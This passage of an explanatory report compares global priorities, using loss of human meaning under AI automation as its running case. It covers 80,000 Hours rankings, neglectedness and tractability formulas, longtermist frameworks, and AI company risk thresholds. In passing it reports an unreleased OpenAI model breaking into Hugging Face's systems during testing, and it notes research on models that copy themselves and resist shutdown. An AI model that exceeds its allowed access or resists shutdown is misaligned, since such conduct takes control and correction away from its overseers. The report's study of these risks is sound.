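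The career guide ranks loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics as nearly tied for first place. It ranks great-power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change below them. The 80,000 Hours website lists the emerging priorities as the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment, "s-risks" (risks of suffering on a vast scale), the use of AI to improve decisions, space governance, and catastrophic misuse of AI. Todd thinks the right person could do even more good by pioneering work on one of these than by joining a top-three field.

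Estimates of how many people work on each problem strongly affect this order. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing AI risks of all kinds. The career guide takes its figure for alignment and control research from a 2025 analysis that counted roughly 600 technical researchers and 500 others. Tens of people work on concentration of power, and only a handful work on how to treat digital minds.

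Estimates of neglectedness depend on which spending the analyst counts. The world spent around $130 billion on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks in 2024, according to the 80,000 Hours career guide. Much of this would not help against a new engineered virus, and by the guide's guess, under $100 million goes to the most effective work against the worst cases. Pandemics look well funded by the first figure but more than a thousand times more neglected by the second. 80,000 Hours prefers figures in between, usually $1 billion to $10 billion.

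The ranking also depends on 80,000 Hours' assumptions. The organisation says factory farming and global health would rank higher if it gave up its views on transformative AI, existential risk and future generations. Since April 2025 it has concentrated on AI and stopped actively investigating other problems, so its judgements about them will gradually go out of date.

### Loss of meaning is not on the list

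80,000 Hours does not list loss of meaning among its main problems or emerging priorities. This omission is only weak evidence that the problem deserves a low rank, because 80,000 Hours says its list probably has significant gaps. Without published scores, outsiders can't tell whether the staff considered loss of meaning and rejected it, included it in another problem, or never assessed it.

The closest entry to loss of human meaning is *Gradual disempowerment*, a short profile that 80,000 Hours labels "exploratory". It mostly concerns who controls the economy, the state and culture. In one of its examples, media companies use AI to make ever more addictive content, which reshapes what people want. The profile also allows that some forms of disempowerment could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems manage a society of happy people. Someone who believes that a meaningful life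 requires real influence over one's society would see that outcome as a loss.

80,000 Hours lists gradual disempowerment because the stakes could be so high, even though it says it is unclear what anyone could do about the problem and recommends more research as the best way to help. Uncertainty about solutions therefore would not by itself explain why loss of meaning is missing from the list. To be listed for the same reason, loss of meaning would need a plausible case that it could be comparably bad.

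### When extra money is worth more later

The formula breaks down when nobody is working on a problem. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, points out that any progress from zero would require an infinite percentage increase in resources, which leaves tractability undefined. The donor's third applicant could face this difficulty if nobody else funds work on human purpose in automated towns. An easy solution is to drop the percentages and estimate what the first $1 million would achieve. 80,000 Hours avoided the difficulty in its scores by assuming that most problems already received at least $1 million, since someone is usually working on them.

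Another objection in the same critique is that the middle terms of the formula are irrelevant because they cancel. They do cancel, so anyone who can directly estimate the good done by an extra dollar doesn't need the three factors. Usually people can't, so it helps to estimate the size of a problem and the money already going to it separately.

A more serious difficulty is that extra money sometimes becomes more valuable as a field grows. A campaign for a referendum on AI surveillance might need 100,000 signatures. The first 50,000 achieve nothing unless someone pays to collect the rest, so a donor who gave elsewhere because the campaign already had a lot of money could be making a mistake.

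Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how much work a problem needs, the expected benefits of working on it often grow logarithmically with resources, even if success comes all at once. Suppose a research question will take between $1 million and $1 billion to answer, and each tenfold range is equally likely. Increasing total spending from $1 million to $10 million gives a one-third chance of success for $9 million. The next third costs $90 million and the last costs $900 million. Early spending therefore adds more to the chance of success per dollar than later spending.

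This reasoning fits AI alignment research better than the signature campaign, where everyone knows the threshold. It also fits whole fields better than single organisations. A new institute may need ten staff before it can do anything useful, even in a field where the thousandth researcher adds less than the hundredth.

### Crowded fields and future funding

Climate change can be given a low priority because so many people already work on it. Critics may find this perverse, and Cotton-Barratt says such a claim should make us suspicious. He responds by separating two meanings of "high priority". A problem's absolute priority is how much the world should spend on it in total, and its marginal priority is how much good the next dollar would do. He compares two deposits of gold, one small and near the surface, the other large and deep. The first miner should dig at the small deposit, but the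 next ten should dig at the large one because most of the gold near the surface will be gone.

Both answers can be right for different people. A government may need to spend far more on climate change than on biosecurity, even though a private donor does better to fund biosecurity. 80,000 Hours writes for individuals, so its ranking would be a poor guide to dividing a national budget. Cotton-Barratt also makes an exception for anyone in a crowded field who has a much better way of making progress than the field's typical project.

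A problem can also be neglected for a good reason. A perpetual motion machine would be very useful, but hardly anyone works on one because the laws of physics rule it out. Neglect is a better sign that a problem deserves more work when the reason for it is bad, such as that those who would benefit haven't been born and can't vote.

A field can also become much less neglected within a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that governments and grantmakers spend about $1 billion a year on AI alignment and control. If Anthropic's co-founders gave that work just 1% of the $112 billion they have pledged, they would roughly double its budget for a year. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would then do about half as much good. Whether a donor should give before the co-founders do depends partly on how urgent the work is.

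### Counting the same advantage twice

People who use the three factors informally can easily count neglectedness twice. Suppose an analyst asks experts how much an extra $1 million would achieve in each field in the table above, and they correctly reply that it would solve a hundred times as much of the problem in the $100 million field. If she records this as a difference in tractability and then adds points because the field is small, she will conclude that money goes 10,000 times as far there. The formula prevents this error because it defines tractability by a percentage increase in resources, and a 1% increase achieves the same in both fields.

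Some analysts instead define tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar. That also works, provided they treat neglectedness as one reason a problem is tractable and don't score it separately.

Analysts also have to decide whose work to count. Few scientists work directly on preventing the causes of ageing, but much of biomedical research contributes indirectly. 80,000 Hours chose to count only resources deliberately devoted to a problem, because it found indirect contributions too hard to measure. This makes ageing look very neglected, so the analyst has to lower its tractability score to compensate. If $10 million goes directly to a problem and another $990 million helps indirectly, doubling the direct spending increases the useful work by only 1%. Loss of meaning may be a similar case, since congregations, schools and sports clubs give people a sense of purpose for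 reasons unrelated to AI.

### How much guesswork about tractability matters

Funders can look up budgets and can at least argue about the size of a harm, but estimates of how much work a solution will take are mostly guesses. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, argued that these guesses matter less than one might think. For a research problem, his simplest estimate was

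expected benefit per dollar = (B × p) ÷ (R × ln(y/z))

where B is the annual benefit of a solution, R is current annual spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the probability of success by the time the total reaches y. The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm.

He applied this to nuclear fusion, assuming a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each extra dollar brings an expected benefit of about $22. If the same chance of success required 10,000 times as much spending, the logarithm would be 9.2 and the benefit about $11. A hundredfold error in the required spending would therefore only halve the estimated benefit. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reaches a similar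 conclusion from the three-factor formula. It argues that someone who thinks one problem is 100 times as tractable as another must believe that the first is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that there is no feasible plan for solving the second.

The logarithm doesn't dampen errors in p, however. If fusion had a 0.5% chance of success instead of 50%, each dollar would return only 22 cents. Disagreement about AI alignment is largely disagreement about p. 80,000 Hours reports that some researchers think nobody can solve the problem with current methods, while others, many of them at AI companies, expect developers to solve it in the normal course of their work. Extra alignment research has little value if the pessimists are right, because it will fail, or if the optimists are right, because developers will solve the problem anyway. It is most valuable if the problem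 is hard but soluble, and most people in the field work on the assumption that it is.

Cotton-Barratt designed his model for problems that a discovery, such as a malaria vaccine, might solve. He says it does not apply to some work, such as distributing mosquito nets. Much of the work on loss of meaning would probably resemble distributing nets, because no single discovery would restore everyone's sense of purpose. A funder would have little basis for estimating tractability until it had run trials to measure how much each programme helped.

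Extra work can also make a problem worse. A safety project might help a company build more dangerous systems, or a programme to give people purpose might leave them feeling patronised. A logarithmic score can't represent such cases because negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm, so analysts who use these scores need to consider the chance of harm separately.

### From a problem to a project

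Donors pay for particular projects, and projects within one problem can differ in effectiveness as much as the problems do. Todd describes a data set of health treatments in which the most effective prevented about 60 times as much ill health per dollar as the median, and 15,000 times as much as the worst. Mistakes in the original analysis exaggerated the top result, but the best treatments were still far better than average after corrections. If projects on one problem were ten times as effective as comparable projects on another, and the best project on each were 60 times as effective as the median, the best project on the lower-ranked problem would still do six times as much good as the median project on the higher-ranked one.

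Cotton-Barratt treats the value of a project as roughly the product of the area, the type of work, and the team. On this view, a weak team can waste most of the advantage of working in the best area. Comparisons between areas also depend on how broadly one defines them. Malaria looks more promising than global health as a whole because it is one of the best parts of global health. An advocate can therefore improve a problem's rank by describing only its most promising part.

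Ranking whole problems still helps people who must choose a problem before they can compare projects. A student deciding what to study can't inspect the jobs that will exist in ten years, and no foundation has time to read every proposal on every subject. But the donor already has three proposals to compare. If the biosecurity group has no clear plan and the team studying purpose has tested a programme in two towns with good results, she has a reason to prefer the purpose team's proposal, even if she ranks biosecurity higher as a problem.

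## Urgency, irreversibility and what can wait

Suppose the donor can pay for one project this year and another next year. The biosecurity group would prevent 10 units of harm whichever year it starts. The auditors who look for hidden loyalties would prevent 4 units if they start this year and none if they start next year, because by then governments will have signed ten-year contracts for AI systems that nobody has checked. She prevents 14 units if she funds the auditors first and biosecurity second, but only 10 if she funds biosecurity first, even though biosecurity prevents more harm than the auditors in either year.

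The order depends on how much each project would lose by waiting a year. The audits come first because they would lose 4 units, while biosecurity would lose nothing. She should switch the order if biosecurity would lose more than 4 units, for instance because someone might release a pathogen in the meantime. A problem can also be urgent when the harm is decades away, if the chance to prevent it will disappear sooner.

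### Leaving problems to advanced AI

Some people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) think the only urgent problem is alignment, which means making sure such systems do what people intend. They argue that if alignment fails, AI will take over and nothing else we prepared will matter, and that if it succeeds, aligned systems can solve the remaining problems better than we could.

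MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster than chemists can, a chemist who searches by hand today helps patients only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

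They reject the argument as a general rule because some things, such as elections, treaties and human learning, would still take about as long as they do now even as research sped up. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate the strain on decision-makers, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

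A problem can therefore wait only if capable help will arrive before the problem does. Preventing seizures of power cannot wait, because a group might use AI of middling ability to take over a country or an AI company, and would then control the much better systems that came later.

For a problem to wait, it must also still be possible to act on it once help arrives. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could shape how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, but once one of them has built superintelligence, that country has no reason to share.

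Even when a problem passes both tests, early work can bring help forward by a few months, widen access to it, or make AI advisers less likely to flatter the politicians who consult them. Sometimes people can postpone the problem instead. For example, an agreement not to send probes beyond the Solar System would leave time to consult superintelligence about who should own other stars, but countries would have to reach that agreement first.

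All these tests depend on forecasts of the order in which AI abilities will appear. A funder who leaves a problem for superintelligence to solve loses little if superintelligence arrives in three years, but if it takes thirty, she has left the problem alone for a generation.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

Missing a deadline matters most when the consequences last. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to value lasting consequences. They consider some feature of the world, such as a law or an institution, and an event that creates or prolongs it. The value the event adds is

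change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Persistence is how long the feature lasts if the event happens. Contingency is the share of that time that would not have occurred without the event. It is 1 if the feature would never have existed otherwise, and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway. Significance is the average value per year that the feature contributes during the extra time. If V is the feature's total value, T is its duration and Δ means "the change in", the formula becomes

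ΔV = (ΔV ÷ ΔT) × T × (ΔT ÷ T)

The durations cancel, so the equation is true by definition. Like Cotton-Barratt's formula, it breaks a hard estimate into easier ones.

Suppose a teacher founds a music school that lasts 50 years and is worth 10 units a year. Without her, someone else would have opened the same school 20 years later, and it would have closed on the same date. The school's significance is 10 units a year, its persistence is 50 years, and its contingency is 0.4, because 20 of the 50 years depended on her. Multiplying the three gives 200 units, the value of the 20 extra years. *Visualizations of the significance, persistence, contingency framework*, a forum post, uses examples of public spending in Oslo to distinguish significance from persistence. Flu vaccines and snow sculptures both matter for one winter but differ in significance. Stone sculptures may be less pretty than snow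 ones, but they persist for longer.

Significance is easy to get wrong when a feature's value changes over time. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a feature that can contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It would have existed in the middle two periods anyway, so the event adds only the first and last, which are worth 9 units. Significance is the average over those two added periods, 4.5. Multiplying it by a persistence of 4 and a contingency of ½ gives the correct total of 9. Using the average over all four periods, 3.75, would give 7.5.

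Uncertainty can cause a much larger error. Suppose a new institution worth 1 unit a year is equally likely to last 10 years and exist only because of its founder, or to last 1,000 years and be one that others would have created anyway. The founder adds 10 units in the first case and none in the second, so the expected gain is 5. But the average persistence is 505 years and the average contingency is ½, so multiplying the averages gives about 252. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by defining each factor in terms of the change in expected value and expected duration. The mistake is easy to make in practice because the longest-lasting institutions may be those that somebody was bound to create.

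The framework can be used within the three-factor one to estimate importance. An analyst can estimate urgency by doing the calculation twice, once for acting now and once for acting later, and taking the difference.

### Why longtermists put survival first

Human extinction is permanent, so the effects of preventing it persist about as long as any effects can. This matters a great deal to longtermists, who give great weight to future generations. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion future lives. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. The paper proposes a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

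In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) argues that humanity should first make itself safe, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then pursue that future. Unlike most mistakes, extinction cannot be corrected later. On this plan, most questions about what gives life meaning can wait until humanity is safe.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. If many possible futures fall in between, people can also do a lot of good by making a mediocre future better.

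### Raising the chance of survival or the value of the future

That possibility is the subject of *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in August 2025. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). S is the probability that humanity avoids a near-worthless future this century. F is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids that outcome, as a percentage of the best feasible future.

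MacAskill's illustration, which is close to his own view, puts our chance of survival at 80% and the value of the future, if we survive, at 10% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible future's value (20% of 10%). Perfecting the futures in which we survive would add 72% (80% of 90%), which is 36 times as much. Other starting points give very different ratios.

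| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

Nobody knows how to make the future perfect, so it is more useful to compare removing the risk with making modest improvements. If S is 80%, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

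MacAskill adds that the worlds we save may be worse than average. *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026), a longer statement of the argument, gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The future they save then has an average F of 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average across the two cases.

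He also guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. But he concludes only that the two deserve comparable priority, because he doubts that work on Flourishing is as tractable. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment on its own, but laws on the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space need many governments to agree. Some of these issues also arise late, and superintelligence may arrive before a new field produces results.

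The low value for F needs defending too. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at peace, and argues that it could still fall far short of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by the gambles we should accept. If the common-sense utopia is worth 10% as much as the best feasible future, we should give it up for an 11% chance of that future and an 89% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse, and could reasonably take their refusal as evidence that such a utopia is worth far more than 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view isn't intuitively obvious. A commenter in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns against imagining that a future with a low percentage must be barren or hollow.

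### Can loss of meaning wait?

A donor could reasonably leave loss of meaning until later if people can recover from it. In a safe and wealthy world, they would have time to try many ways of living, and AI systems could help researchers find out which ones work. People who lose one vocation often find another. The harm from waiting would then be limited to the years without purpose that early work could have prevented.

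Even a small chance that the loss becomes permanent changes the case. In the earlier example, AI lowered the life satisfaction of 100 million people by half a point, a loss of 50 million WELLBYs a year. If people recover after 20 years, the total loss is 1 billion WELLBYs. A 1% chance that the loss lasts 10,000 years adds an expected 5 billion. If the longest plausible duration is 1,000 years, the same 1% chance adds only half a billion, and the temporary loss matters more.

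MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a challenge close to loss of meaning, which they call "value erosion". They discuss how competition could drive gradual disempowerment and so wear away parts of life worth preserving, whether or not people ended up better off. They include new competitive pressures among the problems where some chances to act may disappear early.

Lost skills may be easier to recover than they seem. If the last stonemasons retire without apprentices, a capable AI system could probably work out their methods and teach them to new masons. Recreating a town that needed masons and admired good ones would be harder.

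Institutions could do more lasting damage. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government could use AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The government would train an AI system to uphold the constitution, give the system control of the police and army, and store copies of it in several places. The original could be reloaded periodically to check that newer systems had not drifted from their purpose. If the constitution gave humans no part in public decisions, later generations might be unable to change that, even if their lives came to feel pointless.

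A lock-in doesn't have to be permanent from the start. In Forethought's example, leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 years to secure another 40. The last chance to stop them could come long before anyone has the technology to stay in power forever.

People's values could also become fixed. Forethought expects that, with enough technology, parents could choose their children's preferences. Parents who had lost interest in achievement might have children who never wanted it and so would not feel its loss. This could be the most lasting form of the problem, since nobody would ask for a remedy. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this technology to come late, so most of the work on this danger can probably wait.

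The tests therefore support a fairly narrow set of early actions. Governments could set dates in their laws and contracts when they must reconsider handing a job to AI. Large programmes to restore people's sense of purpose could wait until someone knows what works, except where people need help now. The third applicant's research has a deadline, because researchers need to interview people about their sense of purpose before AI takes over their town's skilled work. The analysis can wait, and AI may later do it in minutes.

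### Could a safe, rich future without meaning be an existential catastrophe?

Humanity might survive for a million years in peace and comfort, with AI systems doing everything that matters and hardly anyone feeling that their life has a purpose. Being safe and rich would not rule this out as an existential catastrophe under either Bostrom's or Ord's definition. Bostrom's covers both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. It includes "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation reaches its full technological powers in a dismal and irreparable way. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he includes dystopias from which humanity can't recover, even if the people living in them want them.

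Whether it qualifies depends first on how much of the value of a life comes from meaning. For hedonists, who think wellbeing consists only of good and bad experiences, a million pleasant years without a sense of purpose would keep most of their value, though the lack of purpose would count as a loss if it felt bad. On an objective-list view, wellbeing also includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of blissful "happiness machines" with no real autonomy or growth, and say that someone with this view might think it had lost almost everything of value. A hedonist might object to a future in which people spend resources on striving and achievement instead of on producing more bliss.

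On the objective-list view, losing a sense of purpose isn't always a catastrophe. A world where people felt useless could keep much of its value if they still had deep friendships and understood the universe far better than we do. Humanity might also lose most of its potential while people felt as purposeful as before, if AI companions gave everyone a strong but false sense of achievement.

The loss must also be permanent, which is harder to judge if people are free to leave their situation but never do. If potential means the best future still open to humanity, these people still have theirs. Forethought's discussion of lock-in suggests a stricter view, since some of its main examples are societies whose rulers could change course at any time but predictably won't. On that view, a million years of predictable contentment without purpose could count as the destruction of potential even though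 people were always free to leave.

Finally, analysts disagree about how much value must be lost. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100%, MacAskill's *Supplement* treats a future as near-worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A comfortable world worth 5% is above that threshold, so it would count as a failure of Flourishing. In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about MacAskill and Assadi's argument, a commenter treats being locked in below 10% of possible value as an existential catastrophe, so the same world would qualify.

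This classification matters a great deal to a strict follower of Maxipok. With a threshold of 10%, they would give top priority to preventing a future worth 9% and none to improving one worth 11%. Multiplying S by F avoids this problem because a loss of value counts the same whether or not it is classed as existential. Even if permanent loss of meaning is existential, it could still rank below engineered pandemics because it is less likely or harder to prevent.

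Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to defining existential risk this way. They say the field's dominant approach defines it by the loss of very large quantities of value, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. Their objection matters especially for loss of meaning, because a monk, a trade unionist and an economist might disagree completely about whether the comfortable world had lost anything important.

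### Doubts about the far future

Sceptics argue that, extinction aside, the effects of almost anything we do will fade over the centuries. Forethought replies that technology may remove the causes of past change, such as rulers dying, children rejecting their parents' values, rivals invading and inventions upsetting the social order. Society could then settle into a lasting state, even though its history has been unpredictable so far.

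The essay also argues that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, it gives a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If all life on Earth ended, it gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. These are one author's guesses about events with no precedent. They show that persistent effects other than extinction are possible, but are weak evidence about how likely any particular one is.

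Even when an effect will last, a donor may be unable to tell whether it will be good. A law that reserves some jobs for people might preserve their sense of purpose for centuries, or it might make them feel more useless by keeping them in work they know a machine could do better. If the donor can't tell which is more likely, a longer-lasting effect increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, without giving her a reason to support the law. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse.

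Harris (2023), in *Summary*, outlines another challenge, from the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk raises the average to five. If the risk is 1% per century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 to 100. Either way the gain is one century, far less than the vast future longtermists have in mind. To get the larger gain, they have to argue that risk will fall sharply after a dangerous period and then stay low. Anyone who hopes to protect people's sense of purpose for 10,000 years needs the same assumption, since extinction would end that benefit too.

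### Duties to people now alive

MacAskill accepts that we have special obligations to people alive today, and thinks these obligations generally favour work on survival. That work doesn't need longtermism to justify it. He calculates that, at $10 million per life, removing a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States would be worth over $1 trillion to Americans.

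These obligations also weaken the case for leaving loss of meaning until later. A translator who loses her sense of purpose at 58 gains nothing from a remedy discovered after her death. The years she loses are few compared with 10,000 years of human history, but her government owes her something that it may not owe to people in the distant future. It also owes her protection from a pandemic. A donor who cares mainly about people now alive can ignore lock-in and compare how much harm each project would prevent in their lifetimes.

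## The thresholds that AI companies and regulators use

An AI company that is about to release a model usually keeps a short list of dangers rather than ranking problems against one another. A danger has to meet certain criteria to get on the list. Listed dangers get evaluations, safeguards and staff, while others may get very little, even if they would have ranked highly in a comparison of expected harm.

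### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about how the company decides which capabilities to track. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. An engineered pathogen could meet all five.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How an engineered pathogen could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | A model coaches a novice through the laboratory work |
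| Measurable | Tests of models that closely track the potential for that harm | Evaluators test how far a model helps at each of five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches OpenAI's threshold for severe harm | An outbreak kills thousands of people |
| Net new | An outcome that the same people could not bring about, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | The novice could not have made the weapon with textbooks and a search engine |
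| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could remedy | People fall ill before anyone can respond |

OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

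OpenAI currently sets two thresholds for each of three groups of capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and it then needs safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented danger, for instance by helping an expert design a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate protections.

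A second list, the "research categories", covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. One is a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI commits to studying these capabilities and developing tests for them.

### What has changed since August 2026

Crossing a threshold can delay a company's work and increase its computing needs. In August 2026 OpenAI judged that a coming model called Astra (unrelated to the Indian risk database of the same name) might be Critical for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest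 planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. Because the break-in also prompted these measures, they are only partial evidence that thresholds work.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework but gave no date or new criteria. At the start of December, the latest published version was apparently still the one from April 2025. OpenAI used the framework's Critical rating for Astra in September, in *Path to Astra*. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI used the rating again in November, for a model that finds security flaws.

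The checks on each model have changed more than the list of dangers has. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing certain training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release.

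It is less clear who does this work. Constantin (2026) writes that the Financial Times reported the disbandment of OpenAI's preparedness team in July, but that OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Loss of meaning under OpenAI's criteria

Loss of meaning has a plausible causal path, in which a model does a profession's work more cheaply, clients leave, and people who built their lives around the profession find nothing to replace it.

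Measurement is harder, because OpenAI tests models, not the people who might lose their sense of meaning. An evaluator can check whether a model translates contracts as well as a professional, but can infer little from the result about whether translators will lose their sense of purpose. That also depends on what their clients do, what other work they find and what else they have in their lives. A survey could detect the loss, but only after the model's release, and OpenAI wants a warning beforehand.

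OpenAI's definition of severe harm is a bigger obstacle. In the earlier example, a half-point fall in life satisfaction among 100 million people for ten years was as bad as about 1.8 million deaths. That many deaths would be far above OpenAI's threshold, but OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and has no rule for converting life satisfaction into any of them. The loss may not count as economic damage either, since automation that leaves people without purpose could raise output.

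Loss of meaning could still reach the threshold indirectly, through suicides. If despair raised the suicide rate among those 100 million people by 2 per 100,000 a year, 2,000 more of them would die each year. OpenAI would then have a reason to track suicides, but the millions who lived on without a sense of purpose would still not count toward the threshold.

Whether the harm is "net new" depends on how we describe it. Many people lost their sense of purpose when mines and mills closed, long before 2021. But the criterion takes scale into account, and nobody could have automated most of the world's skilled work at once with the tools of 2021.

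The last criterion excludes most versions of the problem. A gradual loss of meaning isn't instantaneous, so it would have to be irremediable to qualify. It might qualify if an AI-enforced constitution permanently kept humans out of public decisions, but not if people recovered after 20 years.

OpenAI can put a danger that nobody can yet measure into its research categories and work on better tests. But a danger must also have the potential to contribute to severe harm to qualify for those categories, so better tests alone would not get loss of meaning onto either list. OpenAI would have to broaden its definition of severe harm, or someone would have to show that the loss leads to deaths or economic damage on the required scale.

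### Dangers that OpenAI moved off the main list

Persuasion is the closest precedent for loss of meaning. OpenAI used to track the risk that models could change people's beliefs or behaviour, but stopped in April 2025. It said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, without saying which ones it failed to meet, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which could also be said of loss of meaning. OpenAI still prohibits using its products for political manipulation and investigates misuse.

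Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over OpenAI's new framework. Some praised its clearer categories and emphasis on newer threats, such as models that evade safeguards. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the main list to the research categories, although a nuclear weapon could easily cause severe harm. It gave several reasons, including that fissile material is hard to obtain and that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A severe danger can therefore drop off the main list partly because a company can't test for it.

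OpenAI addresses some concerns related to loss of meaning through rules for how its models behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October 2026 the company made human agency one of five core values for its models, meaning the models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. This could protect people who use a chatbot, but it does nothing for a translator whose clients use one.

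### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, set required protections for each level of AI capability. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that general commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with provisions for external review.

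A deep, worldwide loss of meaning might be large enough to call catastrophic. Protections that depend on a model's capabilities would still suit it poorly, because the size of the loss would depend so much on what employers, clients and governments did with the model.

### The European test

The European Union's AI Act applies a broader test to the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A "systemic risk" must be specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products and services that other companies build on a model.

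This definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm need not be sudden. A large fall in people's sense of purpose could qualify as harm to society as a whole, but it would be difficult to show that advanced capabilities caused it. If translators lose their work to cheap models that are much less capable than the best ones, the harm isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The case is stronger if mathematicians lose their sense of purpose because the newest models prove theorems that no earlier system could.

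The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over a model

Companies that sign must also look for other systemic risks. They start from the kinds of harm in the Act's definition, list the risks that their model could pose, and decide which of these are systemic. Loss of meaning could be included at this stage, but only if the company that made the model adds it.

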